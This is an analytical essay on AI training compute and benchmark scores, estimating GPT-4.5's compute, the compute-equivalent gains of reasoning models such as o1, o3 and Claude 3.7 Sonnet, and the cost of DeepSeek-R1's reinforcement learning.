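The gains from GPT-4o to o1-preview look less exceptional beside OpenAI's previous step, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Epoch AI measured 33% on GPQA Diamond and 21% on MATH Level 5 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose training compute it estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4o scored 16 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 27 points higher on MATH Level 5. If GPT-4o used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's upper estimate, the added compute would account for about 5 and 6 of those points. On MATH Level 5, GPT-4o therefore beat the compute prediction by about 20 points, as much as o1-preview did afterwards. OpenAI was already getting large gains without much more compute, but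 they came faster with o1-preview, which appeared four months after GPT-4o, compared with eleven months between that version of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) calls the model "our largest and best model for chat yet" and attributes its gains to more compute and data, along with changes to architecture and optimisation. The *GPT-4.5 system card* describes it as building on GPT-4o and scaling pretraining further. Neither document gives a compute figure.

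The pattern of earlier GPT models suggests that GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual increase at about 100 times for each whole number in the GPT series, so half a step, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, is a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, also spoke of "aiming for another 10x jump" in a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. He said that no single cluster was large enough, so OpenAI had to train across several.

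Epoch AI has estimated the hardware. Its range is 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format usual for training. Meta and Nvidia reported using about 40% of that peak in their own large training runs. At the same rate, the low end for GPT-4.5 would be

40,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

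and the high end about 5.6 × 10²⁶, or 6 to 27 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If training across several clusters reduced the rate to 30%, both figures would fall by a quarter.

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives a much lower estimate for GPT-4.5 of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times GPT-4's compute. The list groups GPT-4.5 with models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, so only the hardware estimate can be used to test whether GPT-4.5's scores match its compute. Epoch AI also based its spending estimate on hardware, because it had more evidence about the cluster and the length of the training run than about total FLOP.

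### Where GPT-4.5 landed

Most of the scores below come from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 announcement. The o1 scores on the first three tests come from earlier OpenAI posts, and the PersonQA results come from *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. SWE-Lancer Diamond consists of software engineering tasks, and MMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini (high effort) |
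|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 53.6% | 71.4% | 77.3% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 74.4% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 48.9% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | 23.3% | 32.6% | – | 10.8% |
| MMMLU | 81.5% | 85.1% | – | 81.1% |
| PersonQA | 28% | 78% | 55% | – |

More pretraining helped with mathematics and science. GPT-4.5 closed three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on GPQA, and about two-fifths on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. It led on factual questions, where a long chain of thought helps little if the model never learned the fact. o3-mini, a small model, scored far higher than GPT-4.5 on AIME but far lower on SWE-Lancer Diamond.

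Llama 3.1 405B is a good baseline for testing whether GPT-4.5 followed the earlier compute trend, because Meta published the figures behind Llama's training compute. Llama scored 51% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's testing. By the hardware estimate, GPT-4.5 used 3.2 to 15 times as much compute. At 12 percentage points per tenfold increase, that adds 6 to 14 points, for a predicted score of 57% to 65%.

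OpenAI's 71% is higher than predicted, but two adjustments would put it within the predicted range. OpenAI's GPQA score for GPT-4o in the same table is almost 5 points above Epoch AI's, so Epoch AI might have measured about 67% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also came out seven months after Llama 3.1 405B, and training methods improved in the meantime. If they became four times as efficient each year, seven months of improvement would raise the prediction by 4 points, to between 61% and 69%.

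A blog post, *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, reached a similar conclusion with a different fit. It used eight Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, released by Meta within eight months. The short period should limit the effect of better training methods, leaving compute as the main difference. When the fit was extrapolated to ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 fell on or above the pretraining trend. Allowing for efficiency gains of four times a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 gave very similar results.

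A reader commented that training after the pretraining stage had become more effective, and possibly more focused on the benchmarks in question. The objection has some force, because OpenAI said it had used new techniques to train GPT-4.5 with data derived from smaller models. It is impossible to tell from the finished models how much of GPT-4.5's score came from pretraining, so improvements at later stages could be masking a smaller return on pretraining.

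Epoch AI's score-based estimate also suggests a weaker result than GPQA does. Across the benchmarks Epoch AI used, GPT-4.5 scored like a model trained with 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between a ninth and a half of the hardware estimate. If the hardware estimate is right, GPT-4.5 scored below the compute trend on a typical benchmark. This is not strong evidence of a shortfall, because the score-based method is often wrong by a factor of two and sometimes by a factor of five. GPT-4.5 scored close to what the old trend predicted on GPQA. It may have scored lower than predicted across a wider set of tests, and there is little sign that it scored much higher.

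That result is hard to reconcile with the model's reputation. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors*, presented the launch as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to stay ahead. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* found the benefit of the new parameters hard to see. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

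These critics were comparing GPT-4.5 with its rivals, many of which had improved through methods that needed less compute. GPT-4.5 cost developers 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token. A model can follow the compute trend exactly and still disappoint if its competitors have improved more than their training compute would predict. The starkest comparison is with o1-preview, which scored 70% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests, about the same as GPT-4.5, and probably took well under half the training compute.

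### GPT-5 and the weakening link with total compute

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-5, in August 2025. Epoch AI judges that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Most language models had previously used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. The reasoning methods of late 2024 made it worthwhile to expand those later stages, which were still so small that tripling their compute added little to the total.

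In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer using the new methods could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training and get the same overall performance as one spending $200 million and $2 million without them. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving on pretraining a rough estimate from limited data, and says it varies by benchmark. The comparison covers only the final training run and leaves out the experiments needed to develop the methods, which were expensive.

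Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training because, under pressure from competitors, it lacked the time, the computing power for experiments and possibly the data to do so at that size. Epoch expected this to be temporary, because this later stage of training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of total training compute, and further growth would then require much bigger budgets.

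In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. Denain's slope predicts a gain of about 6 points on GPQA Diamond from tripling compute. GPT-4 scored 33%, and OpenAI reported 83% for the released o3. Some of that 50-point gain came from better data and pretraining methods and some from reasoning training, but very little can have come from an increase in total training compute.

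### Weaknesses of the fits

Compute fits that include closed models can be circular, because some of those models' compute is estimated from benchmark scores. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI fits an S-curve for each benchmark to models with known compute, reads off the compute that would match the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. A model whose compute is estimated this way will lie near the curve almost by construction. For example, GPT-4o's estimated compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP equals the known compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and the two models have nearly the same scores on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5.

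Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. On GPQA Diamond, a 2.2-fold error in compute shifts the prediction by 4 points and a fivefold error shifts it by 8, so poor compute estimates for GPT-4o cannot account for a 21-point jump. Epoch AI did not apply the method to o1 or o3. If it had, their high scores would have produced high compute estimates, and the chart would not have shown the jump.

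Differences in data and training methods are harder to dismiss, especially in mathematics. Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came out five months apart in 2024 and were trained with almost the same compute, 7.9 and 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They scored 22% and 58% on MATH Level 5. That 36-point difference between two non-reasoning models is larger than any gain in the table for o1-preview and o1-mini. A high mathematics score at a given compute is therefore weak evidence of reasoning training unless the models being compared share most of their other training. GPQA Diamond scores vary less, but DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with a twentieth of the compute of GPT-4, which scored 33%.

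Fits also work badly before the steep part of the curve, where scores are almost no help in predicting how fast later models will improve. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, most models in Denain's data did no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, and some did worse because they got the required answer format wrong. The 34-billion-parameter Yi-1.5 scored 6%, when random guessing would give 25%.

AIME has the same weakness, because GPT-4o solved only about 3 of the 30 problems. Suppose an older model solved one problem and a newer model with ten times its compute solved three. The fitted steepness would be 1.17, and reaching o1's 74% would take roughly 600 times the newer model's compute. If the older model had solved two problems, the steepness would be 0.44, and reaching 74% would take more than 20 million times the newer model's compute. Because a single problem changes the estimate this much, the rise from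 9% to 74% is among the least useful results in OpenAI's launch post for a comparison with the compute trend.

Adding reasoning models to the fits is easy only when their compute is known. Denain's analysis includes one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. It outperformed older models trained with the same compute, as did two small models from other developers, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3. Denain attributes all three results to algorithmic progress in general. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids the need for compute figures by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the scores alone.

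## The jump expressed as equivalent training compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to produce the same improvement without it. For o1, one can use a fit of benchmark scores against training compute to estimate how much compute a non-reasoning model would have needed to match it, then divide that amount by GPT-4o's training compute. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated this factor at about 9 for o1 on GPQA Diamond.

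### From a score to a factor

The measure follows a definition from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which compares techniques that improve a finished model, such as access to a calculator or a better prompt. Because percentage points are not comparable between tests, the paper converts each improvement into training compute. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

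Ho and Berg applied the idea to reasoning training in four steps:

1. They collected the training compute and benchmark scores of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-curve to them.
2. They paired a reasoning model with the non-reasoning model it probably came from, for example o1 with GPT-4o.
3. They found the reasoning model's score on the curve and read off the pretraining compute that went with it.
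4. They divided that compute by the training compute of the non-reasoning model.

This calculation assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 1.25 with each tenfold increase in compute. That slope is invented, chosen so that the result matches the published figure for o1. The base model scores 49% and the reasoning model 76%.

- The log-odds are −0.040 and 1.153, a difference of 1.193.
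- The number of tenfold increases needed is 1.193 / 1.25, or 0.954.
- The compute-equivalent gain is 10^0.954, or about 9.

The example assumes that the base model lies on its family's curve. If the base model scores higher than the curve predicts, the method includes the difference in the gain from reasoning. For instance, if GPT-4o already performed like a model trained with twice its compute, o1's reasoning would account for a factor of only 4.5 rather than 9.

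### The estimates

The figure of 9 is for o1 at high reasoning effort. Ho and Berg also compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3 at high effort. They repeated the comparisons on MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, but had no Mock AIME score for o1 at high effort. They summarise the gains on the three benchmarks as on the order of 10.

The other pair of models comes from Anthropic. Going from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave factors between 1 (no gain) and 100, again centred on about 10. This wide range partly reflects real differences between tests. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's factor was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. But the OpenAI models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while the Claude models did the opposite, even though both tests consist of competition mathematics.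 This makes it hard to rely much on any single factor.

Ho and Berg could not add more model families because they had too few data points to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, no compute estimates for Gemini, and no clear reasoning model in the Llama family.

GPT-4.5, which had a larger pretraining run than GPT-4o, provides a rough check. In OpenAI's GPQA results, o1's lead over GPT-4o, measured in log-odds, was 1.4 times as large as GPT-4.5's. If GPT-4.5 used 3.2 to 15 times as much compute as GPT-4o, then matching o1 by scaling up pretraining in the same way would have taken roughly 5 to 45 times GPT-4o's compute. The same calculation for AIME 2024 gives 9 to 190 times. These ranges are probably too low, since GPT-4.5 also benefited from nine months of improvements in training methods, but they make a factor near 10 look reasonable for GPQA.

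Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you* compares models with human test-takers to estimate gains in effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods). GPT-4 scored about one human standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. On Codeforces and AIME, o1-preview, o1 and o3 are also about one standard deviation apart, so each step would equal at least a tenfold increase in effective compute. The essay cites as support OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times o1's compute. That figure almost certainly covers only reasoning training, which was a small part of o1's total compute, so it cannot confirm a tenfold rise in effective compute.

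### How the slope changes the answer

The calculation is extremely sensitive to the steepness of the curve. Here is the same gain, from 49% to 76%, converted with four different slopes:

| Source of the slope | Rise in log-odds per tenfold compute | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o only | 2.6 | 3 times |
| Invented example above | 1.25 | 9 times |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o, adjusted for better methods | 1.0 | 15 times |
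| Many model families pooled | 0.5 | 240 times |

The top row uses Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates for the two models. The line is very steep because GPT-4o scored 16 points higher with less than twice the compute, presumably thanks largely to better data and methods. A curve fitted to such models attributes the whole improvement to compute, so it underestimates how much compute o1's score would have required. Ho and Berg give this as a reason they may have underestimated the gain.

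A rough adjustment for better methods is possible. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a model to the text-prediction errors of 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Eleven months separate the two GPT models, so at that rate better methods were equivalent to 2.5 times as much compute. Including this reduces the slope from 2.6 to 1.0 and raises the estimate for o1 from 3 to 15.

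The bottom row uses the slope from Denain's pooled analysis for Epoch AI. Pooling has the opposite bias, because recent small models score well for their compute, which flattens the line. Errors in the compute estimates flatten it too. A factor of 240 is therefore probably much too high, but a line through two points from one family isn't a reliable fit either. The best solution would be to use a series of models that differ only in size, tested on the same benchmark as the reasoning model. OpenAI has such models internally, but outsiders don't have access to them.

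Contamination, meaning the presence of test questions in a model's training data, may also distort estimates of the compute-equivalent gain in either direction. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) warn that AIME 2024 is so widely available online that it is difficult to separate reasoning from memorisation. If o1 and GPT-4o share the same pretraining, questions in the pretraining text could have helped both, whereas questions in o1's reasoning training would inflate the estimated gain. Contamination that mainly affected the newer and larger GPT models would make the fitted curve too steep and the estimated gain too small.

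### The base models of o1 and o3

o1's descent from GPT-4o is fairly uncontroversial. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, state it as a fact, though without giving evidence. The origin of o3 is less clear, and there may be two answers. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that OpenAI built the December 2024 preview on GPT-4o and the April 2025 release on GPT-4.1. The argument is that a reasoning model should have the same knowledge cutoff as its base model, and that models of similar size should cost about the same to use. It is indirect evidence, and AI Futures Project also considered GPT-4.5 as the base of the preview before judging it less likely.

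If the released o3 came from GPT-4.1, a comparison with GPT-4o includes whatever OpenAI had improved in the base model. These factors multiply, so if GPT-4.1 performed like GPT-4o with three times the compute, and o3 like GPT-4o with 30 times, reasoning would account for a factor of 10. The Claude pair has the same problem. Anthropic describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking off, as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an upgrade could include changes other than reasoning training.

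o3 also needed more training compute than o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* examines a chart from OpenAI's o3 launch that plots AIME scores against training compute and puts o3 at ten times o1. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but already scores about 25%. A model with so little training in total would hardly solve any AIME problems, so the axis must show compute for reasoning training only.

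For o1, the added compute barely matters. Even if reasoning training increased the total by 20%, Ho and Berg's upper limit, adjusting for it would only reduce the factor of 9 to 7.5. It could matter much more for o3. If o1's reasoning training took 20% of GPT-4o's compute, about the proportion that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, then o3's, at ten times as much, would have taken 200%, bringing its total to three times GPT-4o's. Part of o3's higher score would then be the gain normally expected from more training compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested much smaller sums in January 2025, when he wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough for "huge gains". He did not say which models he meant.

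### Better training or longer thinking

The compute-equivalent gain counts the effect of longer thinking as if it came from training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps separate the two because users can switch off its extended thinking. Ho and Berg calculated the gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 with extended thinking off, then divided the gains with it on by that figure to isolate the effect of longer thinking. Training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally. Because the gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2 times from each.

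Even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain assigned to training came from longer answers. Toby Ord corrected for this using the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He plotted Claude 3.7's scores against the logarithm of its output length and drew a line through them. The distance from Claude 3.5's score up to that line is the gain from training at equal length. The rest of the gain comes from moving along the line to longer outputs.

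| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord's correction is sound, and it makes an even split hard to defend as a description of what happens at equal output length. The exact shares are less certain because they are calculated in percentage points and assume a straight-line relationship, which cannot hold near 0% or 100%. Ord says that any S-curve would still attribute the larger share to longer output.

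The two effects also depend on each other. As Ord acknowledges, reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long. Without that training, most of the gain from longer output would disappear. GPT-4o, for comparison, gained only five points on GPQA Diamond from voting over 64 answers. Ord's shares therefore understate what reasoning training contributed, though they are the right ones for someone who has to pay for each answer.

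Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes Ord's reading on other grounds. It would attribute a gain to longer thinking only if the model's cost rises relative to what a human would charge for the same task. If a model uses more tokens because it can now complete bigger tasks, at the same small fraction of the human cost, the model itself has improved. By this standard, the o3 preview's ARC-AGI-1 result relied heavily on inference compute, because even the cheaper setting cost about five times what ARC Prize had paid people per puzzle. A long chain of thought on a GPQA question probably costs much less than an hour of a physicist's time, so most of o1's gain there would count as a better model.

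Whichever definition is used, a ratio of training compute leaves out the cost of longer output, which grew 10 to 20 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The hypothetical alternative, a non-reasoning model with ten times the training compute, would also cost more to run, but the increase would be much smaller. If its developer increased parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, each would grow by the square root of ten, and an answer of the same length would take about 3.2 times as much computation. Reasoning training therefore saves a large initial expense but adds a smaller one to every answer, so a company that serves billions of answers may end up spending more than it saved.

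### Comparison with earlier innovations

Epoch AI's overview page *AI software progress* summarizes Ho and Berg's result by calling reasoning models as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design used in nearly all current language models. Whether the comparison holds depends on which estimate of the Transformer's gain is used.

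| Innovation | Compute-equivalent gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues: fit to published models |
| Transformer | 77 at 2017 compute, 352 at 2023 compute | Gundlach and colleagues: small experiments, extrapolated |
| Better balance of parameters and data ("Chinchilla" scaling) | 1.75 to 4 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues: calculation from scaling laws |
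| Mixture of experts | 2 | Gundlach and colleagues: earlier literature |
| Prompting a model to think step by step | more than 9 | Davidson and colleagues: published benchmark results |
| Reasoning training with longer thinking | about 10 (range 1 to 100) | Ho and Berg: GPT and Claude pairs |

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design they replaced, at several sizes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one, and the larger figures in the table continue that trend. Their biggest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a very long extrapolation. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) gives 10 to 50 times for the Transformer at large scale, which is still at or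 above the central estimate for reasoning models. Three smaller improvements that Josephson's team tested together gave 3.5 times.

Calling the jump "as big as the Transformer" is therefore defensible only with the lowest of these estimates. The figures also measure different things, since those for the Transformer measure errors in predicting text and those for reasoning measure scores on mathematics and science tests. It might be better to compare the jump with the normal pace of progress. Epoch AI equates the Transformer with almost two years of general improvement in pretraining methods. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, a tenfold gain would equal about 28 months of progress, whereas OpenAI released o1-preview four months after GPT-4o.

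Gains equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute are not unusual among techniques applied after pretraining. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase. Having a second model pick the best of 100 solutions was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase on a mathematics benchmark, but used 200 times as much compute per answer. Step-by-step prompting required no training but used about ten times as much compute per answer, much like extended thinking. They report each gain with its added compute per answer, which a ratio of training compute alone would omit.

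They also warn that a large factor on one test doesn't make a technique as useful as that much extra compute, because more pretraining improves almost everything. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method of training models on human feedback, improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would, but it didn't help on many other language tests. Reasoning training helps on a much wider range of benchmarks, but OpenAI reportedly found very little improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview in personal writing and editing, so the factor there would be close to 1.

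### Factors that no training run could reach

A compute-equivalent gain describes a hypothetical pretraining run, and for large gains no developer could carry it out. The run would need more text as well as more chips. Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was about the same as the estimate for GPT-4o, used roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. If parameters and data grow equally, nine times the compute would require three times the tokens, or 47 trillion. That is ambitious but imaginable, and GPT-4.5 may have used a comparable amount of compute. A thousand times the compute would require about 490 trillion tokens. Ho and Berg call such a run "purely fictional" because there isn't enough data for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than that of xAI's Grok 4. A developer could add synthetic text written by other models, but this would probably change the relation between compute and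 scores that the estimate depends on.

Small gains near the top of a benchmark can convert to very large compute factors. On the invented curve, going from 49% to 97% equals 650 times the compute, and going to 98% equals 1,400 times, so one more correct answer in a hundred more than doubles the result. On GPQA, the top of the curve is also uncertain. Patel and AJ note that some of the answer key is wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%. If the true ceiling is a few points below 100%, a curve that runs to 100% gives the wrong amount of compute for high scores. The error is small at o1's 76% and grows quickly for the models that followed.

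## Reasoning training on open models with known compute

Estimates of o1's compute-equivalent gain depend on guesses about its base model and the compute OpenAI added. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published far more about R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, including its base model, much of its training schedule and the chip time it took. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics, and its reasoning training probably used only a few per cent as much compute as pretraining.

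### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained the base model, V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then turned V3-Base into an ordinary chat model, V3, and two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper that later appeared in *Nature*, describe R1-Zero as a test of reinforcement learning without any worked examples. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program checked the final answers and whether the reasoning was in the required format. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

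advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves sometimes but not always.

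R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. A majority vote over 16 attempts brought it to 86.7%. Part of the rise came from longer thinking. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped. The later improvement was mostly on hard problems. On the three easiest levels of MATH, accuracy quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while on level 5 it climbed from about 55% to 90%.

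R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable chains of thought, which gave an AIME score of 59.0%. Reinforcement learning raised that to 74.0%. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate most of a set of 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned V3-Base on the full set, which gave 78.1%. A second round of reinforcement learning, with 1,700 steps, raised the score to 79.8%.

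DeepSeek measured the scores in the table itself, except for the o1 scores, which it took from official reports. CNMO is a Chinese secondary-school mathematics olympiad, LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming problems, and SimpleQA asks short factual questions.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 (Dec 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH, 500 problems | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
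| CNMO 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| MMLU | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1's gains resemble those from GPT-4o to o1, with large improvements in mathematics and competitive programming and small ones on tests of knowledge. R1 improved little at repairing software because, according to Guo and colleagues, those tasks take so long to grade that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on them.

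Memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the mathematics gain. V3-Base's knowledge ended in July 2024, before that year's CNMO, and DeepSeek's later training used mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023. R1 still beat V3 by 36 points on CNMO, compared with 41 on AIME.

### Two imperfect baselines

Comparing V3 with R1 understates what reasoning training added, because V3 had already learned some of R1's reasoning. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1 built on DeepSeek-V2.5, meaning it trained V3 on some of that model's output. This probably helps explain why V3 scored 39% on AIME when GPT-4o scored 9%.

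Comparing R1-Zero with V3-Base may instead overstate the effect of reasoning training. V3-Base had no training in following instructions, so some of the rise from 15.6% may reflect learning to finish an answer in the right format. Its pretraining text also included many worked solutions and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The two comparisons give AIME gains of 41 and 62 points, and the contribution of reasoning training probably lies between them.

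Good non-reasoning baselines became harder to find after 2024. In *The promise of reasoning models*, Epoch AI suspects that xAI trained the non-reasoning version of Grok 3 on the output of reasoning models, because it does so well on the 2025 AIME. A baseline can also be newer than the reasoning model it is compared with. R1 is only 2.8 points above V3 on Epoch AI's capability index, but that version of V3 is an update from March 2025, two months after R1.

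### How much compute the new stage took

V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens). Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning required about 2 trillion generated tokens and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That would add 18%, for a total of 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Figures that DeepSeek published later imply a much smaller increase. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, R1 took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 comes to $294,000, whereas Erdil had estimated about $1 million for reinforcement learning alone. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's compute at 3.75% of V3's pretraining compute. On the same basis, all 147,000 GPU-hours come to 5.5%.

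The training schedule points to an even lower number. R1-Zero made 10,400 × 512, or 5.3 million, attempts. If every attempt had run to the length limit, they would have contained 0.21 trillion tokens, about a tenth of Erdil's figure for R1. Generating a token and training on it takes about 8 operations per active parameter, so R1-Zero would have used at most 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of V3's pretraining. Its share of chip time is probably higher because chips do much less arithmetic per hour when they generate text one token at a time. Reasoning training thus probably added no more than 5% or 6% to V3's compute, even with R1-Zero included. (None of these figures covers DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a smaller model.)

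On GPQA Diamond, Denain's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute predicts a gain of 0.3 points from 5.5% more compute and 0.9 points from 18% more. R1 beat V3 by 12 points, the gain that slope predicts from ten times the compute. The slope comes from many model families and probably makes this factor of ten too high, but the distilled baseline biases it downward. The jump therefore does not come from guesses about OpenAI's compute.

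R1's third stage shows that training a base model to reason can take little compute once the right data exist. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 800,000 examples, totaling about 4.3 billion tokens, and went through them two or three times. This used less than 0.1% of V3's pretraining compute and raised the model's AIME score to 78%. However, most of the examples came from a model that had already undergone reinforcement learning, so much of the compute went into producing them.

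Josh You, also of Epoch AI, estimates that reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took about 10²³ FLOP, under 1% of the compute for its base model, Llama 3.1 405B. He estimates less than 10²⁰ FLOP for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, under 0.01% of its pretraining compute. Llama-Nemotron's scores are comparable with those of R1 and o1. But before reinforcement learning, Nvidia had fine-tuned its model on output from R1, and Microsoft had used output from o3-mini. The estimates leave out the compute DeepSeek and OpenAI used to train those models, so they are a poor guide to how much compute it takes to train a reasoning model without an earlier one's output.

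### Scaling the new stage from o1 to o3

A new training stage that starts small can grow fast. OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in four months. Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

OpenAI's chart of AIME scores against reinforcement-learning compute gives a rough idea of the return. The earliest version of o1 scored about 25% with a thousandth of the final version's reinforcement-learning compute. If the final version scored 74%, as in OpenAI's September table, three tenfold increases added 49 points, or about 16 each. That is close to the 17 points per tenfold increase in total compute that Denain found on MATH Level 5. But if o1's reinforcement learning took 5% of GPT-4o's training compute, the last tenfold increase added only 4.5% to the total, while a tenfold increase in pretraining adds 900%.

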